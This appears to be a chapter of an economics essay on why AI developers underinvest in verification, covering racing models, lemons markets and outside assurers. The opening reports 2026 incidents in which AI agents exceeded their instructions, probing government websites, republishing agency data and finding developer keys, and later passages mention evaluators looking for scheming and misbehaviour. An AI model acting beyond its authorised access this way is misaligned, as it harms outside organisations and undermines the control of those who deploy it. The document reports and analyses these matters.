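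An agent that exceeds its instructions is a problem for both. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching US government websites did things nobody had asked them to do. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Others found keys for developers at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

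The two agencies were outsiders in these incidents, but paying customers also don't want an agent to publish their files or use keys that nobody gave it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) responded to that summer's incidents by advising businesses on how to limit agents' autonomy and contain their failures. If a customer paid for a proof that the software around an agent lets it reach only an approved list of websites and accounts, that proof would protect the customer's data and also every site that is not on the list.

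OpenAI also reacted, even though the agencies had bought nothing in these incidents. It paused training for the second time in three months, under pressure from lawmakers and technical experts. Days later it cancelled the release of a new model, Astra 6.1, that had failed its internal safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Harm to outsiders can therefore hurt a developer well before a court orders it to pay, at least when the harm is visible and traceable.

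In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the buyer's interests conflicted with those of outsiders. AFP's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company refused to remove its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a model without those limits, and the people whom such a system might watch or kill had no part in the negotiation. Making the model more reliable for this buyer, so that it carried out every order accurately, would not protect those people and could make a harmful order more effective.

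President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company warned other customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government penalised Anthropic for having limits, whether or not the company drew them in the right place.

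Other customers may have rewarded Anthropic. OpenAI took the Pentagon contract, and the trade site VKTR reports that 1.5 million users then moved from ChatGPT to Claude. If that number is roughly right, some people will change products for the sake of strangers. It is unclear whether Anthropic gained or lost money overall.

A company can also commit to considering outsiders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty gives directors a legal basis for spending on safety that no customer asks for, but it does not specify how much to spend. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk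 to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus.

Customers of verified AI would pay mainly for the parts of the specification that protect them, not the parts that protect outsiders. A bank would buy a proof that its AI system never sends money without authorisation, but it has almost no reason to buy a proof that the underlying model cannot help a thief break into a different bank.

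## Competition between developers

Competition can deter a developer from writing a proof that it would write if it had the market to itself. Even if a bank would pay the full price of the proof, a rival could win the bank's business before the proof was finished. The externality is a separate problem. A developer that bears little of the harm it causes has too little reason to verify even when it has no competitors.

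### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar products, and each will earn $500 million if neither verifies. If both verify, each will earn $100 million more, after the cost of verification, because of fewer accidents and higher prices. But verification takes six months, and if only one developer verifies, it loses $300 million of its profit to the rival that didn't wait. These invented numbers give the following profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

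| | B verifies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifies** | 600, 600 | 300, 800 |
| **A skips** | 800, 300 | 500, 500 |

If B verifies, A earns 800 by skipping and 600 by verifying. If B skips, A earns 500 by skipping and 300 by verifying. A therefore earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 500 each, though they would earn 600 each if both verified, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

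Let v be a developer's net gain from verification, g the profit it gains by skipping while its rival verifies, and l the profit it loses by verifying while its rival skips. In the table, v is 100, and g and l are both 300. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever v is positive but smaller than both g and l.

If v is negative, the developers would not verify even if they could fully trust each other, so competition is not what stops them. The developer that would gain $45 million from a proof that costs $200 million is in this position. A rule requiring all developers to verify might still benefit strangers, but the developers would oppose it.

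If v is larger than both g and l, each developer verifies regardless of what the other does. If the proof took one month instead of six and the lost business shrank in proportion, g and l would each be $50 million. Both would then be less than v, the $100 million gain, and the dilemma would disappear.

The game can also be a stag hunt, the situation Dalrymple hoped to create. Suppose a developer loses $250 million from reputational damage if it is the only one without a proof. It now earns $550 million by skipping verification while its rival verifies, so it prefers to verify too. But if it expects its rival to skip, it still prefers to skip, because verifying alone earns only $300 million.

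### How a race reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed that teams may neglect safety even when a disaster would leave them with nothing. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

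Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. The cost is that its own AI, which it has a 1/n chance of building first, becomes more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ/(en),

and if this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

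With two teams, and µ (the spread in their capabilities relative to the effect of safety precautions) and e (their enmity) both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level s of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. But if µ is 2, two teams choose full safety even with the same enmity, because cutting corners adds too little to their chance of winning. The danger from a race therefore depends on how much precautions slow a team down relative to the other differences between the teams.

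Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this example. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. With two teams, µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any team's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both teams' capabilities.

### Why most industries do not race to the bottom

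Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing companies will take proper care. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Here a is developer A's payoff when both developers cooperate, b when only A cooperates, c when only A defects, and d when both defect. In the stag hunt above, a is 600, b is 300, c is 550 and d is 500, so A verifies only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does not verify even if it is certain that B will.

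Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from joint success, lose less when a rival cheats, gain less by cheating, or suffer more when everyone cheats. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. A company that ignored the USB standard would gain little, because its plugs would not fit most devices. After the Three Mile Island accident, which hurt the whole nuclear industry, American nuclear companies created and funded their own inspection body. The summary also suggests joint research into the formal verification of AI, which would spread the cost of methods that every developer could use.

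Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't generally compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and her co-authors think this is most likely because customers, liability and regulation already make safety failures expensive in established industries. In the first table, a fine or expected court award of more than $200 million for skipping verification would make verifying the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither developer would have to pay it. Askell and her co-authors argue that these pressures are weaker for AI, partly because buyers and regulators have trouble judging the products and much of the harm falls on third parties.

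This answer makes the race premise depend partly on developers not paying for the harm they cause and customers not rewarding safety. If both of those changed, competition would do much less damage and might even help. The paper also acknowledges that other industries may avoid the race for reasons that apply equally to AI.

Industries can sometimes discipline themselves, but a regulator's backing seems to help. The nuclear industry's inspection body has an agreement with the federal regulator, which can impose sanctions. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider this body more successful than Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme without such backing.

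### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing developers would go than developers under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

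In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held every lab to the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

Each month of delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together). Under the common rule, another month is worth taking if it reduces this hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least

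Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. At Gan's values, the common rule requires 0.25 percent and the racing lab 8.3 percent. The first term, Nr, is only 0.75 percent, and it exceeds r because each lab bears just a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

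Removing the contest but not the hazard externality reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. In a milder scenario, where full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, that average falls to 44 percent, so the contest no longer accounts for most of the gap.

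The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to the value that produces this split. Gan therefore attributes to the contest all the speed that the other motives cannot explain. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. Gan notes that the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, although a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than the average future.

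The model also fixes each lab's safety effort at 5 percent of its computing power. Gan's labs choose how fast to go but not whether to verify anything, so the results apply to verification mainly because it takes time. A shared delay of at most 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, not counting any accidents that proofs prevented. If every lab instead had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance would fall to 54 percent, and the labs would respond by racing faster.

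Sharing every discovery immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of a rival's progress, which does not remove the rival's lead the way sharing its research would. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it would also help foreign rivals.

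### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, the title uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Gan, the one-page text calls on each company to set up four layers of controls and audits:

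1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they pursue the intended goals, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Oversight of the results by an independent committee of the board.

The companies also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. None of the four layers requires a machine-checked proof.

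The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

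Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. The Accord could reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but the model does not measure how effective audits and board oversight are.

The Accord faces a similar problem with verification. Because it has no penalties, it leaves the profits in the first table unchanged and cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. It could help in a stag hunt if outside auditors convinced each company that the others were taking the same precautions. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from them. A law requiring verification from every developer would remove the option of skipping it, even if developers remained free to race in other ways.

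### When one developer holds back

One developer's restraint has a limited effect in Gan's model. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule applies to all three.

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026, and its cancellation of Astra 6.1, showed that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay despite competition. However, OpenAI paused the second time under outside pressure, after the agents had probed government websites. The episode is therefore better evidence that a visible failure can make a developer pause than that a developer will pause to prevent one.

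Events before the failures support the race argument somewhat more. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers in a hurry might act this way, but the dismissals do not establish that competition was the reason.

OpenAI does not seem to have believed that caution would ruin it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu writes that at the time the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

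### How much time a proof would cost

The delay depends on what the developer wants to prove. It is getting shorter for ordinary software that an AI writes. A gatekeeper needs a world model first, though developers can reuse that world model for later AI models. Developers cannot yet produce a general guarantee about a chatbot, however long they delay its release.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 US order that asks developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to federal agencies for review 30 days before release. A proof that developers could complete during the review would not delay release any further.

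Even a one-month delay could be expensive if the prize is large. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that falls one month behind two level rivals sees its chance of winning drop from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. The chance falls to 24 percent if the lab is six months behind and 17 percent if it is a year behind. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the first month would cost the lab about $1.6 billion in expected value, eight times the price of the $200 million verification package in the earlier example.

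But that calculation concerns a delay in reaching advanced AI, and selling one product later need not cause such a delay. A developer can train its next model while it finishes the proof for the current one. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would be more disruptive, because hardware that runs only code that has a proof could delay the research itself.

How much a developer gains by releasing first is also uncertain. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House official Ryan Baasch counts at least five leading labs and says that one overtakes another on some benchmark every week. Close rivals make skipping verification more tempting, but if the lead changes that often, a developer that releases a month late may lose only a month of sales. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better than the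 first company in a market, and they present their own analysis as a pessimistic scenario.

A proved product could even be the first that some customers can use. Ammann's point that many businesses cannot get the robustness they need from AI implies that, for them, an unproved product does not compete with a proved one. Suppose such customers would add $300 million of profit to the first table, shared equally if both developers verify. If B skips verification, A now earns $600 million by verifying and $500 million by skipping, so A verifies. But if A verifies, B earns $800 million by skipping and $750 million by verifying, so B skips and earns more than A. Both developers would verify only if the extra profit from these customers exceeded $400 million.

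## Buyers who cannot judge assurance

Verifying a product wins a developer extra customers only if buyers can tell that product from one whose developer has no evidence for its safety claims. Most buyers find this hard, whatever form the assurance (evidence that a system is safe or correct) takes. A buyer who cannot judge a claim has no reason to pay extra for it, even if a failure would hurt only that buyer.

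### Akerlof's model

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Sellers of good products cannot get a higher price for them, so those products may disappear. This is called a lemons market, after American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose that some sellers offer an AI system they have truly verified, while others offer an ordinary system with an empty claim of verification. These are invented values and costs:

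| | Worth to a buyer | Cost to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Truly verified | 140 | 125 |
| Empty claim | 100 | 90 |

If buyers could tell verified systems from unverified ones, both would sell. Verification adds 40 to the system's value and 35 to its cost, so it is worth having by a margin of 5.

Now suppose buyers know that half of the offers are genuine, but not which half. An offer is worth 120 on average, so they will pay at most 120. The verified sellers would lose 5 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers realise that the remaining sellers' claims are empty, and the price falls to 100 or less. This is a market failure even if the system could never harm an outsider.

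If a share q of the offers is genuine, buyers pay up to

100 + 40q.

Verified sellers need at least 125, so they survive only if at least 62.5 percent of the offers are genuine.

Even that may not be enough for software, because a software company chooses whether to verify, whereas the owner of a used car cannot change how well the factory built it. If 90 percent of the offers are genuine, the price can reach 136. An honest seller then earns 11 on each sale, while one that skips the proof but still claims to have verified its software earns 46. Every seller can gain 35 per sale by cheating, so the honest share will shrink unless somebody catches the cheats.

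The verified system's failure to sell does not prove that buyers were unable to judge it, though. If they valued it at only 120, they would not buy it even if they could judge it perfectly.

### From used cars to security software

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the idea to software in 2001. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, he says Akerlof's mechanism, along with several other bad incentives, helps explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where competition is fairly strong. But the evidence he offers is that security specialists frequently complain about the problem. The paper does not measure how many good products disappeared or why.

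Akerlof's model leaves out the fact that the manager who chooses a product is often not the person who suffers when it fails. Anderson observes that managers often buy inferior products from big-name suppliers because this is the safest way to keep their jobs if something goes wrong. They do so knowingly, so better information would not change their choice.

A rival explanation is that the sellers are ignorant too. The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) calls security a market for "silver bullets", in which neither side knows what works. It cites a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. Companies with weak controls had apparently not noticed the weakness,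 whereas the buyer of a bad car soon does.

The survey shows that buyers are ignorant, which Anderson would accept. The blogger admits to having only anecdotes about sellers, and suggests comparing sellers' claims with how many incidents their customers later suffer.

If sellers do not know which products are good either, those with good products have no special reason to leave, so the market need not collapse in the way Akerlof describes. But sellers still earn no reward for quality, and forcing them to reveal what they know would achieve little. Proofs have an advantage here because a developer that proves a property learns something about its own product and also gains evidence to show customers.

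### An experiment with AI lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first experiment on how hidden differences in quality affect people's use of AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions, ten each on whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned about ten cents.

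Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons only 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the participants were not told how many. The groups also saw different information:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. All good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well on tests and would fail in use.
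- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed every lemon. The researchers tried this only with nine lemons.

The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own, so a lemon was much worse than no AI at all. The table shows how often an AI system would be right if a participant picked one blindly, and if they picked only among those with high scores. The last column gives the extra coins participants earned per ten decisions when they could see the scores.

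| Lemons out of ten | Blind choice | Choice among high scores | Extra coins earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

With six lemons, using AI was a good bet only if participants could see the scores. Participants who saw them chose fewer lemons in all three settings but used AI about as often as those who did not.

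Participants' estimates of the number of lemons in the market also barely improved, even though they received feedback after every decision. They guessed too high when lemons were rare and too low when lemons were common. When the market had nine lemons, participants who had no information or only the scores still handed about a third of their decisions to AI.

These mistakes matter for Akerlof's model, which assumes that buyers know the average quality. If 70 percent of verification claims are genuine but buyers believe that only half are, they pay 120 instead of 128 and drive honest sellers out of a market that could have supported them. If half are genuine but buyers believe that 70 percent are, honest sellers survive, but buyers overpay and the cheats do very well. The experiment tests only how buyers behave. It cannot show either outcome, because its sellers were simulated and could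 not leave, and its prices were fixed.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions. But even when participants could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time, they gave it only 58 percent of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average over the whole session. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A seller of verified AI could therefore lose some customers even after convincing them that the product is good.

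### What a proof changes

A machine-checked proof seems like an ideal fix for a lemons market because anyone can recheck it, whereas an accuracy score may come from a test the seller chose. If only verified sellers can produce a proof that passes, buyers don't need to trust anyone's claims. They can run the checker, pay up to 140 for systems whose proofs pass, and treat the rest as ordinary.

Economists call the general version of this argument unraveling. When sellers can credibly reveal their quality at no cost, the best seller does so first, to escape the average price. That lowers the average price for the others, so the next best seller follows, until only the worst remain silent and buyers can infer that silent sellers have the lowest quality.

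A harmful program can still pass the check if its specification leaves something out, as with the banking program in the first section that set every account to zero. A customer could recheck that program's proof in seconds, find it valid and still lose all their money. Few buyers could spot such a gap in the specification of a realistically sized program.

A valid proof of an unhelpful property works like the high scores that some of the lemons had. It is true, and it misleads. Suppose again that half of the sellers are genuine, and that a share β of the others can show a valid proof of something unimportant. Among the sellers with proofs, the genuine share is

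0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5β).

If β is one third, as in the experiment, 75 percent of the proofs are meaningful. Buyers then pay up to 130, so the verified sellers stay. If β rises above 0.6, the share of meaningful proofs falls below 62.5 percent and the verified sellers leave. Proofs therefore help even buyers who cannot read them, as long as impressive but empty proofs are hard to produce. AI that writes proofs cheaply could make empty ones easier to produce.

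Dodds, a researcher who has sat in on many sales calls for Galois, which does formal verification for clients, describes the problem from the seller's side in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*. A project may produce a theorem a thousand lines long. Its exact meaning matters a great deal, but the client probably cannot understand it. Dodds has not read the detailed model behind the seL4 proofs, and guesses that most seL4 users have not either. They rely on the shorthand that somebody "formally verified" it.

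Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats to explain what its proofs for the cryptographic library AWS LibCrypto did and did not cover. Dodds of Galois found that caveats like these tend to disappear as people inside the client's company explain the result to each other. The engineers receive technical results and caveats, and pass on simpler versions of both. The chief technology officer hears only the simplified results, and the publicists then announce that the system has no bugs. Nobody lied, but three months later somebody finds a terrible bug and everyone is angry. The proof may not have covered that part of the system, or it may have permitted the behaviour, or the client may have changed something the proof assumed.

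Sellers can also save a lot of money by offering a weaker guarantee when buyers would not notice the difference. Galois proved one version of its LibCrypto theorems for a fixed set of key sizes and another for keys of any size. The descriptions sounded almost the same, but the second version took nearly as much work again as the first. A less scrupulous company could prove only the first and let its customers assume it had proved the second.

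Buyers could still get help judging specifications. A trade body could write one good specification for, say, payment software, and buyers would then only have to ask whether a product met it. A buyer could also have an AI system look for bad programs that satisfy the specification, such as the one that empties every account.

Buyers face a further obstacle when the AI runs on the seller's own computers. To recheck the proof, they also need the program, which the seller may want to keep secret. Even if the seller shows it to them, they still need to know that it is the program actually in use, a difficulty that Ammann's thesis also raises. Somebody with access to the seller's systems may have to check both for them.

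### Certificates, warranties, reputations and tests

Erlei and colleagues review research on other markets where disclosure or certification has partly solved the problem of hidden quality. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, customers moved to the cleaner ones and practices improved. In experiments with certification, buyers paid sizable premiums for quality that a credible third party had verified. Public report cards for healthcare providers influenced patients, but gave providers a reason to avoid risky cases. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthy food tend to use them, but makers of unhealthy food often do not. Most of this evidence concerns products much simpler than AI.

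A warranty could discourage cheating without an outside judge. Suppose that a verified system fails 1 percent of the time and an unverified one 20 percent, and that the seller promises to pay the buyer W after a failure. At a price of 140, a seller who passes off an unverified system as verified earns 50 before any warranty payments, compared with 10 from selling it honestly for 100. The expected warranty payment, 0.2W, cancels the extra profit of 40 when W is 200. An honest seller of verified systems would then pay only 2 per sale on average.

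But the warranty has to grow as failures become rarer. If the unverified system fails only once in a thousand times, W has to be 40,000, nearly 300 times the price. To collect, the buyer also has to notice the failure, prove that the system caused it, and find the seller still solvent. A warranty therefore works well for the mistakes a travel agency's chatbot makes every week but poorly for catastrophes. A seller who does not know how often its product fails may also offer a generous warranty out of overconfidence.

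Reputation has the same weakness with rare failures, because a system with a dangerous flaw can earn a good name for years before anything triggers the flaw. For common failures, customers in the AI market have some advantages over participants in the experiment. A handful of large developers dominate the market, and customers can remember what happened with each of them. Participants couldn't do this because the researchers replaced the pool of systems after every decision.

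Outsiders can also test products. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes hallucination rates, which measure how often leading models guess when they do not know a fact. A buyer can compare these rates without trusting any developer, and a developer that reduces its rate can expect customers to notice. The lemons problem is much weaker for attributes that outsiders can test this way.

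Buyers cannot rely on tests to judge the risk of very rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. Even then, the result doesn't show how the system will handle an attacker, who chooses inputs to make it fail. Proofs are most useful for these kinds of failure, so buyers have the most trouble judging verification by its results in the cases where they most need it.

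### Who judges the assurers

Buyers who cannot judge a product can ask an expert, but then they have to judge the expert. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes this problem in the country's AI assurance market, which has more than 524 companies and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap says the quality of what these companies sell is "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but their quality is hard to determine, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues them. The roadmap also cites a report from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

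The government considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals, and asked a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of necessary skills before any certification scheme. It judged the market too immature for the other two, partly because technical standards are still developing. It left certification of AI products out of scope, so customers could not use the plan to find out whether a particular system is safe.

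Assurance may be a growing market of uncertain quality because buyers want it but cannot tell good from bad, or simply because the market is young. The roadmap does not say whether careful assurers are losing business to careless ones, as Akerlof's model predicts they would.

The quality of assurance also depends on who pays the assurer. Anderson compares two ways of evaluating secure computer products. Under the Orange Book, the American government evaluated products that it was going to rely on. Under a later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory. Vendors could now choose whichever laboratory asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The threat of losing their licence was supposed to keep laboratories honest. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the result unsatisfactory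 in every one. Bad evaluations are probably more common among disputed cases, so his experience does not show how common they were overall.

Lax assessors can drive out strict ones, just as empty claims drive out proofs. A cheat prefers a lax assessor. If buyers treat all certificates alike, an honest seller has no reason to pay more for a strict assessor, who then loses both customers. A certificate can even harm the buyer. Anderson gives the example of somebody who disputes a forged digital signature in court. If the signing product is certified, the judge may be less willing to order its maker to hand over the technical documents that the victim needs.

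American proposals for AI could repeat this arrangement, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses laws under which the state would license private "independent verification organizations" to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme for up to five of these organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by being too lenient.

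Supporters of private verifiers reply that they understand the technology better than an agency would and that competition keeps them up to date. That is plausible, but verifiers compete for developers' business by giving developers what they want, which may be a quick pass. Licensing assessors helps only if some actually lose their licences. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has proposed public registers of assurers, published disciplinary decisions and, once insurers offer it, compulsory professional indemnity cover. These would supply some of the sanctions that Anderson found missing.

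A customer with enough bargaining power could also insist on an audit before it buys. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, expects some large businesses to do this, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). If the buyer names the auditor, the seller cannot shop around for one.

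### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. These arrangements are the most serious attempt so far to let someone other than the seller see the evidence about leading AI models.

Anthropic first turned to the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

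The second arrangement avoids the payment problem. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic does not pay METR for this, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Few assessors can afford to do the same. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess.

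Even an unpaid assessor works on the developer's terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Under the terms Anthropic announced two days later, it cannot veto a METR report but can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

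An early result shows how much readers still have to take on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Disclosing the omissions is much better than hiding them, but outsiders cannot recheck the conclusions as they could a proof.

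METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. That lends some support to the "silver bullets" view, because at least on this question, the developer did not have a clear answer either.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests in a six-week project, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial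 and reward). The fourth assessor is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report that. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contract work than assessment.

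These assessors may well find problems that no customer could, and their reports could make it harder for a developer to exaggerate its safety. They are less help to a customer comparing two suppliers, because assessors differ in their assignments, access and publication rules. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

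None of the announced assessments concerns a machine-checked proof, but an embedded assessor would be well placed to handle one. It could run the checker on the developer's confidential program, confirm that this was the program in use, and publish the specification with the result. Customers would not need to see the program or rely on the assessor to interpret ambiguous evidence, but they would still need someone on their own side to read the specification.

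## Why software security was underfunded

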